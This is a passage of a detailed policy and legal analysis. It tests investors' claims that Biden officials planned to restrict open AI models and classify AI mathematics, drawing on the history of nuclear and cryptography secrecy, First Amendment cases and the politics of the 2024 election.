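Other parts of the report gave the investors real grounds for concern. NTIA listed measures the government might one day use, including licensing before release, a ban on publishing certain weights, and orders for hosting websites to remove them. It suggested that existing export law might authorize such measures and named the Export Administration Act, most of which Congress had replaced in 2018. NTIA also said it had not examined the legal questions in detail. This limited attention to the law suggests that the agency was not preparing a ban.

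NTIA also admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor or respond to many of these risks. Its plan depended on what it called the "policymaking runway", the time between the first closed model with a given ability and the first open model to match it. Officials would test the leading closed models to see what open models might soon be able to do, and use that time to decide how to respond.

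That interval has since become very short. By the summer of 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3, which has published weights, had reached the frontier, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*. People on both sides of the debate over open models can cite it. That July, Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that open models give American developers and security teams more tools. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory safety tests and tighter controls on the chips and copying techniques that help China build such models, but did not call for a blanket ban on open weights. A US ban on domestic releases would now do less than it might have done in 2024, because the most capable open models come from abroad.

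The publicity after the July podcast came too late to have much effect on NTIA's report, which was heavily footnoted and appeared two weeks after the podcast. Lobbying by a16z may have changed officials' minds, since the firm had been making its case for nine months. But if officials listened to the objections and then recommended leaving open models alone, they had not settled the matter in May.

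### The export rule of January 2025

The Biden administration returned to the question in its last week. The AI Diffusion Framework, which the Commerce Department published on January 15, 2025, mainly governed where American companies could send advanced chips. It also introduced the first licence requirement for exporting model weights, which applied to some closed models but exempted open ones.

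The requirement covered only weights that a company kept private. A developer above the threshold would therefore have needed permission to copy its private weights to a data centre in India, but could have posted the same weights online for anyone, including people in China. The department also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, so each stronger open release would have exempted more closed models.

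Officials said they exempted open models because the best ones were still behind the best closed models, and because the benefits of letting people publish weights outweighed the risks for now. Export law had also long exempted most published information. The exemption for open models looks strange as a security measure, but it had little effect at the time, since even Meta's largest open model was well below the threshold. As in July, officials based their decision on conditions at the time and could have revisited it.

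The rule on weights burdened companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which the investors said the government meant to protect. A developer could avoid the rule by publishing its model's weights, as a16z had been urging developers to do.

The rule on weights never took effect. The Trump administration dropped the framework that May, saying it would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries that Biden had placed in a second tier.

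### A plan or an option

These two decisions are very hard to reconcile with a secret plan to ban open models. Raimondo, one of the three officials Horowitz named, ran the department that made both. If the White House had settled on a ban by May 2024, her department published the opposite policy for the rest of that year. The January decision is the stronger evidence, because the election was over and the administration no longer had any reason to placate investors. It was writing the first American controls on model weights and chose to exempt open models, though it could have tried to include them.

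The documents are much more consistent with officials considering restrictions than with a plan to impose them. Biden had asked whether to restrict open models, a government contractor had proposed doing so, and NTIA listed ways to do it and kept them in reserve. Horowitz was right in early 2024 that the study might lead to restrictions. A second Biden administration might have imposed them if a model had crossed one of NTIA's thresholds, and startups would have had little influence over where officials set the limits.

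In May 2024 an official could truthfully have told the investors that the government had not decided about open models and might restrict them if they became dangerous enough. That would have been close to the conditional answer about physics that both men report, but very different from the message Andreessen described to Douthat, that the days of writing code and freely releasing it were over. An official who said that was either giving a personal opinion or describing a policy that the administration later rejected twice.

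## Could the government classify the mathematics of AI?

No law in force in 2024 would have let the White House make the mathematics of AI secret. But Congress had once passed a roughly similar law for nuclear weapons, and the official whom Andreessen and Horowitz quote evidently had it in mind. The official's claim that branches of physics "went dark and didn't proceed" in the Cold War is exaggerated but has a real basis. The claim about AI is much weaker, because most of the mathematics is already public and the First Amendment protects people who publish it.

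### How nuclear physics became secret

Physicists began censoring themselves before the government asked them to. By early 1939 they knew that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus and release more neutrons, which made a bomb conceivable. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee at Columbia University, tried to persuade colleagues in America, Britain and France to keep their results from Germany, according to Quist's history of the American secrecy system, *Security Classification of Information*. He failed that year, partly because of poor communication with the French group. In April 1940 an admiral told a government committee that the scientists should impose whatever censorship they thought necessary and the government would do nothing. By June, eighteen months before the United States entered the war, a committee of scientists was reviewing papers on fission before journals published them.

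This voluntary secrecy may have affected the war. One of the withheld papers showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. The discoverers of plutonium also kept the details out of print until after the war, as Inference recounts.

The Army took over the bomb project in 1942 and imposed much stricter secrecy, which Congress continued in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The act created a category called Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power. The bill's first draft had left basic science unrestricted, but legislators could not find a workable way to separate science from technology.

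Restricted Data differs from other official secrets in two ways. Anything within the definition is secret from the moment someone discovers it, without an official having to decide that it is. Lawyers and historians call such information "born classified" or "born secret". Information can also be Restricted Data even if the government doesn't own it and didn't pay for it. As Quist points out, a private citizen could work out a piece of Restricted Data and then have no right to possess it.

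The best contemporary evidence for the official's account comes from John Manley, a Los Alamos physicist who had helped to run the declassification system. He wrote in Physics Today in November 1950 that "considerable portions" of physics, chemistry, mathematics and three other subjects were advancing "in a secrecy imposed by law". So the government had put some mathematics under legal secrecy, as the official implied. But government laboratories kept working on these subjects, and the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952.

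Private research did sometimes stop at the government's request. In the 1960s four companies had government permits to study gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian nuclear agency, asked them to stop, and Quist reports that they complied. This is the nearest historical parallel to what Andreessen says officials told him about startups. But the commission had unusual leverage because the companies depended on its permits and centrifuges can make fuel for bombs.

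### Which subjects stayed open

The government never classified physics as a whole, even at its strictest. In November 1945, a committee under the physicist Richard Tolman sorted the Manhattan Project's knowledge into three classes. It recommended immediately releasing the elementary theory of chain reactors, most medical research and a wide range of instruments. It recommended withholding the nuclear properties of certain important isotopes until the international situation was clearer, and keeping weapon designs and stockpile figures secret until the threat of atomic war receded.

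Public fear of anything atomic slowed this down. The commission did not officially name areas where its scientists could publish without a declassification review until September 1948. According to Manley, these included the chemistry and physics of most elements lighter than thorium, which is most of the periodic table.

Congress loosened the system in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, because President Eisenhower wanted a civilian nuclear industry. Under the old act, the commission could release information only if doing so would not harm national security. The new one allowed release if it posed no "undue risk". Figures that Quist collected from the Department of Energy, which later took over the commission's secrets, show how unevenly the subjects opened:

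| Subject | How far the government had opened it |
|---|---|
| Basic science related to atomic energy | All by 1953 |
| Research on controlled fusion | Opened jointly with Britain in August 1957 |
| Civilian nuclear power | All by 1959 |
| Separation of uranium isotopes | About half by 1989 |
| Nuclear weapon technology | About half by 1993 |

The government restricted general mathematical methods less than bomb designs. At Los Alamos, Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann developed the Monte Carlo method, which estimates the answer to a hard problem by simulating it many times with random numbers, and used it to track neutrons through a weapon. Ulam and Nicholas Metropolis published the method in a statistics journal in 1949, while the calculations for particular weapons stayed secret. The method would have been an obvious candidate if the government had wanted to classify a branch of mathematics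 because it was useful for bombs.

Horowitz's shorter claim, that the government restricted nuclear physics in the 1940s and some of the work is still secret, is therefore accurate. Andreessen's phrase "whole entire areas of physics" is defensible for weapons design and isotope separation, and for reactors until the 1950s. It is wrong about physics in general, and he is also wrong that research came to a halt.

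Secrecy also achieved less than the official seems to have assumed. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. A 1997 review for the Department of Energy concluded that classification can delay a country's first nuclear weapon but cannot prevent it. Anyone who learned the secret still needed uranium or plutonium and enormous factories, which governments could watch. The AI equivalent would be advanced chips, which companies sell.

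### The hydrogen bomb article

The government has gone to court only once to stop a private person from publishing Restricted Data. In 1979 The Progressive, a political magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had pieced the design together himself. The Department of Energy asked a federal court in Wisconsin to block the article.

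Such an order is a prior restraint, which forbids publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts strongly presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

Judge Warren (1979) nevertheless ruled for the government in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* He thought the article could help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner, and that wrongly allowing publication could lead to nuclear war, while wrongly blocking it could be corrected. He said the case differed from the Pentagon Papers case partly because Congress had passed a specific law against disclosing this information, which he called the "most vital difference". But he added that the danger would have justified an injunction even without the law, an argument that a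 government trying to suppress a paper on AI would cite.

The government would be relying on a weak precedent. While the magazine's appeal was pending, newspapers published a letter by another amateur researcher, Chuck Hansen, containing much the same information. The government dropped the case, and the article came out in November 1979, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. No higher court ruled on whether the injunction was lawful. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2015) writes in *H-bomb headaches* that the withdrawal looked like an attempt to get out before a bad ruling.

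Wellerstein also explains why the government rarely tried this. For decades it usually answered "no comment" when outsiders speculated about bombs, because telling someone to delete a sentence confirmed that the sentence was right. It was stricter with its own scientists. In 1950 the commission had Scientific American cut passages from an article by Hans Bethe, who worked on secret projects, although some of the same facts had appeared in the magazine a month earlier in an article by an outsider. The magazine destroyed 3,000 printed copies.

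### Patents and cryptography

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers private work in any field, but only if the inventor applies for a patent. The patent office explained in the Federal Register in November 2025 that it must issue a secrecy order if the head of a defence or other interested agency thinks publishing an application would harm national security. The inventor then gets no patent and may not disclose the invention. Each order lasts a year, and the government can keep renewing it.

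The patent office had 5,784 secrecy orders in effect at the end of fiscal 2017, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy 2017* (2017). It had issued 132 that year, including 39 to private inventors whose work the government had no property interest in. *Your patent sucks*, a video on patent law, put the total at 6,543 in fiscal 2025, with 18 new orders to private inventors of this kind. The total is large mainly because old orders stay in force. About 50 of the 600,000 applications the office receives each year, or one in 12,000, end in a secrecy order, according to IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025).

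In the 1970s officials used the act against cryptography, the making and breaking of codes. Cryptography is more like AI than nuclear physics is, because it is applied mathematics and needs no material like uranium. The field had belonged largely to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, until university researchers in that decade began to publish powerful new methods.

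In 1977 an NSA employee, writing from his home address, warned the organisers of an academic conference that presenting papers on cryptography there could break arms export law. The speakers went ahead, but professors presented some of their students' papers so that the universities would defend whoever spoke. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), written for the National Academies, reports that a Senate committee later found the employee had acted on his own initiative.

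The secrecy orders that followed were official. George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, applied for a patent on an encryption device and received a letter threatening him with two years in prison if he disclosed how it worked. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap telephone scrambler. Both orders caused an outcry, and the government lifted them in 1978. *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (Schneier, 2021) reproduces part of an internal NSA history, which shows that two of the agency's departments had opposed the scrambler order. A senior NSA official wrote that so many similar systems were already public that it was "too late to try to close the door". The director, Bobby Inman, chose to "err on the side of national security" and requested the order anyway.

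The NSA then turned to persuasion. From the early 1980s, researchers could send it their papers for review before publication and were free to ignore its advice. The agency objected to two of the first 46 or so papers and settled both cases with the researchers. Wallerstein doubted that other fields could easily copy the arrangement, because cryptography then had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year. NeurIPS, a single AI conference, accepted about 4,000 papers in 2024.

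Export law was the government's last means of control. It treated strong encryption software as a munition, and in the early 1990s the State Department told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, that he needed an arms licence to publish an encryption program he had written. Bernstein sued in 1995. The next year, a federal judge ruled that source code, the human-readable form of a program, is speech under the First Amendment. The judge later ruled that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco agreed, two to one.

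The appeals court withdrew the panel's ruling to hear the case again with more judges, but the government relaxed its rules in January 2000 and the case ended without a final decision. Another appeals court held that year, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment protects source code. As with the hydrogen bomb article, the government had backed down before the judges could set a lasting limit on its power. In 2024, an official could still say that the Supreme Court had never ruled out such controls. But the government had tried for more than twenty years to keep a branch of applied mathematics from the public, and had largely given up.

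### Reagan's directive on fundamental research

President Reagan set the general policy on university science in NSDD-189, a directive of September 21, 1985. The directive, titled *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish, and states that such results should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control of federally funded research at universities and laboratories, agencies must use formal classification, and should decide whether they need it before awarding the money. They may not impose vaguer restrictions on unclassified work.

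The directive would have made it harder to restrict academic AI research quietly. In 2008, after complaints about new restrictions following the September 11 attacks, the Defense Department told its agencies to follow it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research*. But the directive allows exceptions "as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Continuing debate over science and secrecy* described as a loophole soon after Reagan signed it. It also does not cover research that companies pay for themselves, which includes most work on frontier models. And because it is presidential policy and not a law, Biden could have replaced it.

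### Linear algebra and published training methods

Most official secrets are classified under an executive order, not the Atomic Energy Act. Under the order in force in 2024, an official could classify information only if the government owned it, controlled it or had it produced. The order also forbade classifying basic research that was not clearly related to national security. Quist describes how the ownership limit affected nuclear regulators in the late 1970s. They wanted to protect the security plans of private power stations, but the executive order of the time did not cover them, so the regulators had to get a new law from Congress in 1980.

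Linear algebra falls outside all of these powers. The government does not own it, it is not data about atomic weapons, and nobody can patent a theorem. Export rules exempt most published information. Congress would have to create a new category of secret mathematics, and the courts would almost certainly strike it down. Even Warren relied on a finding that Morland's article contained important concepts that were not public, and no judge could find that about a first-year linear algebra textbook. The ban would also cover engineers, statisticians and video game programmers, who use the same mathematics.

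A published training method is more specific to AI but hardly easier to suppress. Backpropagation, for example, calculates how much each of a model's weights contributed to an error, so that the developer can adjust them. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams described it in the journal Nature in 1986. Students all over the world now learn it, and the government has no existing power to withdraw it from the public.

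Officials might try a narrower law that forbids manuals combining published methods into instructions for building a dangerous system. Such a law would follow the government's 1979 argument that public facts can become secret when someone combines them in a revealing way. But a few months after Warren's ruling, the Supreme Court held in *Smith v. Daily Mail* that a state may not punish people for publishing lawfully obtained, truthful information about matters of public significance without a need "of the highest order". The government would have to show that it had such a need to punish the publication of a particular manual, and it still could not stop people in other countries from writing the same one.

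### Unpublished methods

The comparison with the 1940s works best for methods that AI companies have not published, since a few hundred people may know such a method. Companies already keep many methods secret. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the training method, citing competition and safety. Szilard had a similar safety concern when he urged physicists to keep fission research secret.

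If researchers develop a method under a government contract, the agency that pays for it can classify it. If a company develops one with its own money, the government's existing powers to restrict it have gaps. The government can issue a secrecy order if the company applies for a patent, but the company can avoid this by not applying. The Commerce Department can require a licence to send unpublished technology abroad or share it with foreign employees, but the company can usually avoid that rule by publishing. The Atomic Energy Act applies only if the method reveals something about nuclear weapons or their materials.

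To classify private AI methods in general, the government would therefore need an AI version of Restricted Data. A court might uphold such a law in an extreme case, such as a technique that reliably taught a model to design new pathogens. Warren read the Pentagon Papers case as requiring that the harm from publication be grave, direct, immediate and irreparable. A technique that made chatbots cheaper or better at mathematics would not meet that standard, even if China also wanted it. A law that made every AI discovery secret from the moment it was made would cover thousands of harmless ideas along with the few dangerous ones, so it would probably fail in court.

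The government could restrict more research by agreement. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writings for review. AI researchers who accepted security clearances and signed similar promises would give up much of their freedom to publish. This arrangement would be easiest to run with two or three willing companies, so the remark about physics and the claim about the number of companies are more consistent than they first appear. However, none of the administration's published documents proposes such an arrangement, and a startup that signed nothing would remain free to work on the same problems.

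Rivals would also rediscover the secrets. OpenAI did not disclose how it trained o1, a model released in September 2024 that works through problems at length before answering. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method for training a model of comparable ability. Classifying OpenAI's method would have gained the United States very little time.

### Model weights

A set of weights is a particular file, not a general truth that anyone can rediscover, so the government could guard it much as it guards a weapon design. Officials can classify weights that the government owns or has had made under contract. They can also restrict exports, as Biden's officials tried to do with private weights in January 2025. It is less clear that existing export law could stop an American company from publishing its own weights. A new statute would give officials a stronger legal basis for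 doing so.

Nobody knows how the courts would treat such a law. Bernstein won because programmers use source code to exchange ideas, but nobody reads a model's weights that way. In 2001 a federal appeals court in New York upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, holding that the government may regulate what code does even if the code is also speech. A judge could apply the same reasoning to a model that helps people make weapons. Developers would answer that a ban would suppress research. The government would have a reasonable chance of winning if it limited the law to models with proven dangerous abilities.

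So the government's position is strongest for the part of AI that least resembles mathematics. This weakens both the investors' argument and the reply they say officials gave. Horowitz said restricting models means outlawing parts of math, but a law against releasing one dangerous file would not restrict any theorem or textbook.

### A retort, not a workable policy

If his words are taken literally, the official claimed a power he did not have. In May 2024 the White House would have needed an act of Congress to classify privately developed AI methods, and Republicans controlled the House of Representatives. Congress passed the 1946 act a year after Hiroshima to keep control of knowledge that the government had largely produced itself, in secret. AI, by contrast, had developed through decades of open publication by universities and companies in many countries.

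The remark makes more sense as a retort. The government had restricted some physics and some of the related mathematics, so "Yes, we can do that" was a fair answer to a claim that such restrictions were unthinkable, though a poor guide to what the law allowed. Horowitz could reasonably worry about an official who saw nuclear secrecy as a model. Wellerstein has observed that secrecy agencies are usually weaker than they look from outside, and an official who had worked with them might have been glad to leave the impression that they were all-powerful.

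## The meetings as a reason to endorse Trump in 2024

Andreessen and Horowitz first made the physics remark public in a July 2024 podcast explaining why they wanted Donald Trump to be president. AI was one of their three main complaints about Biden, but Andreessen said a proposed tax had finally persuaded him to back Trump. In December, five weeks after Trump won, he gave the May meetings a much larger part in the decision.

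### The case they made in July

The podcast came out on July 16, three days after a gunman wounded Trump at a rally in Pennsylvania and the day after Trump chose JD Vance, a former venture capitalist, as his running mate. Horowitz said Trump was the right choice for "little tech", as Axios' *Tech's billionaires warm to Trump* (2024) reported. Chapter times on the episode's YouTube page, posted by The Ben & Marc Show (2024), show how the two men divided most of their ninety minutes:

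| Subject | Time spent | Main complaint |
|---|---|---|
| AI | about 20 minutes | Biden's order would entrench the largest companies |
| Cryptocurrency | about 15 minutes | Regulators were trying to crush the industry case by case, without clear rules |
| Taxes | about 13 minutes | A tax on unrealised gains would end startups and venture capital |

AI took up more time than any other topic, and more than half of that time went to Executive Order 14110 and its compute threshold. But when Andreessen discussed the tax, he said, "This is sort of the final straw for me," according to Fortune (2024).

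Biden had proposed that people worth more than $100 million pay at least 25 percent a year on their income, with unrealised gains (increases in the value of assets they hadn't sold) counted as income. If a funding round raised the paper value of a founder's shares by $100 million, the founder could owe up to $25 million in cash without having sold anything. Andreessen said founders would have to keep selling parts of their companies to pay the tax, and that nobody would start a company on those terms when Google paid well in cash. He said firms like a16z would cease to exist.

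The actual proposal was less severe, because founders with nearly all their wealth in private shares could have put off the tax on those shares until they sold them, in return for an extra charge. It also needed an act of Congress, and Horowitz conceded on the podcast that it "probably won't get all the way through the system". Lopatto's *The moral bankruptcy of Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, a hostile article for The Verge, quotes that admission.

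Horowitz called crypto "probably the most emotional topic". His firm had started a $4.5 billion crypto fund in 2022, twice the $2.25 billion that Lopatto says it had set aside for AI applications and infrastructure. He complained that Gary Gensler, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, had not met with the firm despite at least half a dozen requests.

Lopatto also found a contradiction in their defence of startups. Andreessen objected to a government that favoured the largest companies, but also to regulators stopping those companies from buying startups. An investor could hold both views, wanting startups to be free either to compete with Google or to sell to it. The complaints fit the interests of startup shareholders better than they fit a general concern about monopoly.

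### Trump's promise to repeal the order

Andreessen and Horowitz cited Trump's promise to repeal Biden's AI order as a reason to support him. According to Ballotpedia's *The Republican Party Platform, 2024*, the Republican National Committee's executive committee approved a platform containing that promise on July 8, and the party's convention adopted it on July 15. The podcast came out the next day.

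In its two-sentence AI plank, the Republican Party (2024) called the order dangerous, accused Biden of hindering innovation and imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology, and promised AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The plank does not mention startups, open models, monopolies or secret mathematics. The crypto plank just above it is more specific, promising to protect Bitcoin mining and people's right to hold their own digital assets. There is little sign in the AI passage that a16z influenced the platform.

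The two investors also had dinner with Trump, apparently at his golf club in Bedminster, New Jersey. According to Sherwood News, Horowitz recalled Trump saying that AI was "very scary, but we absolutely have to win", because otherwise China would. The article calls the dinner "recent" but gives no date, so it may have been before or after July 8.

Which of those two events came first matters less because Trump's promise was older than both. Fortune (2024) reported that soon after Biden signed the executive order in October 2023, Trump began signalling on the campaign trail that he would scrap it. Andreessen and Horowitz therefore didn't get him to make the promise at dinner, though they may have strengthened it. They also didn't need an alarming meeting in May to see which candidate would give them what they wanted on the order.

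### Was it the tax or the meetings?

According to TechCrunch's summary, Andreessen told Weiss on December 10 that the May meetings had played a key role in his endorsement. This is compatible with his account in July, when he said on the podcast that the tax tipped him "on top of everything else". The meetings could easily have been part of "everything else", and the podcast did include the physics remark.

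The two statements conflict only if the meetings alone persuaded Andreessen to endorse Trump. If he had already decided to do so when he left Washington in May, the tax cannot have persuaded him afterwards.

The dates don't help much in choosing between them. Biden had put a tax of this kind in every budget since 2022, most recently in March 2024, so he had already proposed it when the investors went to Washington. Andreessen may have taken it seriously only later, or he may have meant that it was the most important reason, not the most recent. Crypto was another grievance at about the same time. On May 31 Biden vetoed a measure that would have made it easier for banks to hold customers' crypto, although leading Democrats in the Senate had voted for it. Andreessen complained on the podcast about the White House's handling of crypto, calling the situation "totally intolerable". An investor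 who turned against Biden between May and July could have done so for any of these reasons.

There is some reason to give the July explanation more weight. Andreessen offered it at the time of the decision, and he was probably not trying to look noble, since he is very rich and said that a tax on the very rich decided his vote. By December he was helping the incoming administration, and defending a whole technology against government control was a more flattering reason to give. Still, in July he may have been playing down what officials had told him, though he did include the physics remark.

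Andreessen has given other explanations too. After the Rogan interview in November, Hetzner (2024) reported that he had named crypto regulation as his main reason for leaving the Democrats. Bloomberg Law's *Marc Andreessen Bet Big on Trump to Ward Off Tech’s Detractors* (2025) attributed the change to a snub by Biden at the White House in 2024, also based on Andreessen's own account. The snub and the AI meetings may have happened on the same trip, since he also told Douthat that he had failed to see Biden.

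Observers were already arguing about motives in the week of the endorsement. Hendrix (2024), in *Silicon Valley Leaders Cast Their Lot With Donald Trump*, asked three critics of the industry about them. Dave Karpf, who studies media and politics at George Washington University, thought the philosophy disguised a demand for help with crypto. Henry Farrell, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, agreed that a lot of money was at stake but thought the two men sincerely believed that entrepreneurs drive human progress and that anyone in their way is an enemy. He also noticed how hurt they seemed that senior officials were not eager to talk to them.

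Farrell's view seems closer to the truth, and it would explain why Andreessen gives different reasons in different interviews. If Andreessen saw the tax, the crypto cases, the AI order and the snub as expressions of a single hostility to people like him, he would have had no particular need to rank them. The Free Press quotes him telling Weiss that the administration had "seething contempt" for the technology industry. Someone who thinks that way can call the tax decisive in one interview and the meetings decisive in another without lying. But if so, his later emphasis on the meetings is poor evidence of how bad they were.

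Horowitz's later support for Kamala Harris is harder to reconcile with the idea that the meetings settled everything. Biden had left the race on July 21, five days after the podcast, and Harris had replaced him. Fortune (2024) reported that in early October Horowitz told a16z's staff he would make a donation in support of Harris, whom he described as a friend. He added that the firm would not change its position on the election, because Harris's technology policies were still unknown.

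Friendship can explain Horowitz's donation, but not why he thought Harris's policies were unknown. She was the vice president, and by Andreessen's account, very senior people in her administration had told the two investors in May that AI startups were finished and that this was the agenda for a second term. Horowitz could have expected a new president to bring in staff with different ideas. Still, if he had heard a settled plan to close the industry, he would be expected to ask publicly whether she meant to carry it out, or at least to keep his money until he knew. His behaviour fits better with having heard something alarming but provisional.

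### The money, and the other investors

The firm began moving into politics before the meetings. In late 2023 a16z said its partners would start giving to candidates they thought would advance technology, according to Axios. Much of the money went to Fairshake, a crypto super PAC, or political committee that may raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Fairshake supports crypto-friendly candidates of both parties. On May 30, 2024 a16z gave it $25 million, bringing the firm's total contributions to $47 million, FXStreet (2024) reported.

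On the day of the podcast, Chapman and Allison (2024) reported in *Andreessen Horowitz founders the latest to stake Trump* that the two men planned to donate a significant amount to Trump's campaign. Public records show that Andreessen gave at least $4.5 million to pro-Trump super PACs, according to The Free Press. That is about a tenth of what the firm had already given Fairshake by the end of May. The comparison is imperfect because one sum came from Andreessen and the other from his firm, but it suggests that crypto was the firm's main priority in political spending, regardless of what Andreessen later said about AI.

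Many other investors also backed Trump, though they are not known to have heard what Andreessen and Horowitz heard. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and podcast host, held a fundraiser for Trump at his San Francisco home in June that raised about $12 million. Elon Musk endorsed Trump on July 13, within hours of the shooting. On July 17, Sacks posted a list of seventeen supporters from technology and finance, including Andreessen, Horowitz, Peter Thiel, the Winklevoss twins, who run a crypto exchange, and Shaun Maguire of the venture firm Sequoia.

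Semafor reported that a surprising number of less famous donors, many of them middle managers who had grown rich on company shares, had also drifted away from the Democrats. That shift took place over four years, so a private conversation in May 2024 can't have caused it.

Silicon Valley as a whole didn't follow them. Small donors gave Harris $46.7 million within hours of Biden's withdrawal, according to Lopatto, which was about ten times Andreessen's recorded gifts to the pro-Trump groups. At the end of July, more than 100 venture capitalists, including Reid Hoffman and Vinod Khosla, signed a pledge called VCs for Kamala. Mathews (2024) reported that the two camps were fighting openly and spending millions. In late October, Fortune reported that more billionaires were publicly backing Harris than Trump.

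The signatories are relevant to the dispute because they also made their living from startups. Many of them would have lost heavily if the Democrats had abolished AI startups, and they evidently did not expect that to happen. But they had not been at the meetings, and some had interests on the other side. Khosla's firm, for example, was an early investor in OpenAI.

### What voters could have heard before November 5

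A voter who followed technology news could have known much of the story by the end of July, because Fortune reported the physics remark the day after the podcast.

The number of companies was public too. Lopatto quotes Andreessen saying in July that the administration would turn "the two or three companies that they believe are the only companies that matter" into permanent monopolies and destroy the startups beneath them. So he did not add the number after the election, which removes one reason to suspect that his account gained detail as he retold it. But his claim that officials refused to permit startups still appears only in November. The July wording also fits more easily with his having misheard a forecast, since he attributes an opinion to the officials with "they believe" but predicts the permanent monopolies himself.

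The more damaging version, which included the claim about forbidden startups, reached the public too late to affect the vote. Rogan's episode appeared three weeks after the election and Weiss's two weeks after that.

Even the July version is unlikely to have moved many votes. A copy of the podcast's YouTube page shows 156,801 views, some of which may have come after the election. Americans cast about 155 million votes for president, or roughly a thousand for every view. More people would have heard the audio version or read the news coverage. But Fortune wrote at the end of July that AI had not become a top concern for voters, and Andreessen himself said on the podcast that the investors' complaints were "subsidiary" and had nothing to do with the big issues people care about.

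Trump had been promising to revoke Biden's AI order since late 2023, so he did not need the investors' story as a reason to do it. The reasons he gave for his own AI order of January 23, 2025 resemble those in the Republican platform more than the investors'. He wanted systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas", according to Fortune (2025), and he promised to remove barriers to innovation. a16z also wanted to remove those barriers, but this was a common Republican position and is not evidence of what anyone said at the May meetings.

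The endorsement had a clearer effect on Andreessen's own position. By December he had spent about half his time since the election at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's club in Florida, according to The Free Press. Fortune (2024) reported that he was helping to form policy and recruit officials, and not only for Musk's cost-cutting Department of Government Efficiency. He was already helping to choose people for the Trump administration when he told Weiss that the Biden administration had planned to control AI.

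## How the story was used to call AI safety policy regulatory capture

After Trump returned to office, his allies used the story of the May 2024 meetings mainly against Anthropic, the large AI company that most openly favoured regulation. They said Anthropic talked up the dangers of AI to get rules that would shut out smaller rivals, and that the Biden officials who had tried to close the market now worked there. Andreessen had been making the first claim since 2023, so it doesn't depend on what anyone told him in Washington.

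### Baptists and bootleggers

In his June 2023 essay *Why AI will save the world*, Andreessen (2023) divided the people calling for AI rules into "Baptists" and "bootleggers", after two groups that supported Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol. The Baptists sincerely believed that drink was ruining the country, while the bootleggers wanted the ban because they sold illegal liquor. The economist Bruce Yandle had coined the comparison forty years earlier to explain why some rules attract both moral campaigners and people who profit from them. Andreessen's AI bootleggers are executives who would make more money if regulation created "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" (quoted in Fudzilla 2023). He expected the bootleggers to win, and called the Baptists "naive ideologues" whose campaigns tend to end in regulatory capture (quoted in SiliconANGLE 2023).

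Andreessen went further on an a16z podcast that July. He said big companies wanted "a government-protected cartel" in which nobody could enter the AI business without "fleets of lawyers", according to *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the ‘big companies’ that want to regulate* (Confino, 2023). He gave the Dodd-Frank banking reform as an example, as he later did with Rogan. He also said policymakers in Washington were trying to work out how to ban open-source AI, and that this meant telling people "they can't write code and put it on the internet". A spokesperson for a16z declined to say which big companies he meant.

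His phrase about writing code complicates his later testimony. He used it ten months before the meetings, and it is nearly what he told Douthat the officials had said. The officials may have confirmed exactly what he feared, or he may have remembered their remarks in language he had long been using.

The capture argument has four premises, and different evidence bears on each:

| Premise | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
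|---|---|---|
| Large AI companies want rules because the rules would protect them | Internal documents saying so; lobbying against exemptions for small firms | Lobbying for such exemptions, or against regulation altogether |
| The rules would hurt small rivals more than large companies | High fixed costs and no exemption by size | Thresholds that leave startups out |
| Officials would give the large companies what they want | Licences reserved for existing firms; laws copied from company drafts | Laws the companies opposed; antitrust cases against them |
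| The dangers are too small to justify the rules | Years of capable, unregulated models without serious harm | Serious harm, or tests showing that a model could cause it |

The May 2024 meetings are evidence only about officials. If an official did promise to protect two or three companies, that would be a striking sign of what the government was willing to do, but it would not show that any company had asked for protection. A company's selfish motive also would not show that the danger from AI was imaginary, just as bootleggers' profits from Prohibition did not show that the Baptists were wrong about alcohol.

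### Vance, Sacks and Anthropic

People were calling the story regulatory capture by the day after Rogan's episode. A post from that day, reproduced in Power Line's *Is it still a conspiracy theory if it's true* (2024), introduced a short clip of Andreessen as an account of "government regulatory capture". This stretches the term, because Andreessen was describing officials who meant to control companies, rather than companies controlling officials. He had linked the two ideas by describing a bargain in which companies would obey the government in return for protection, but the post blamed only the administration.

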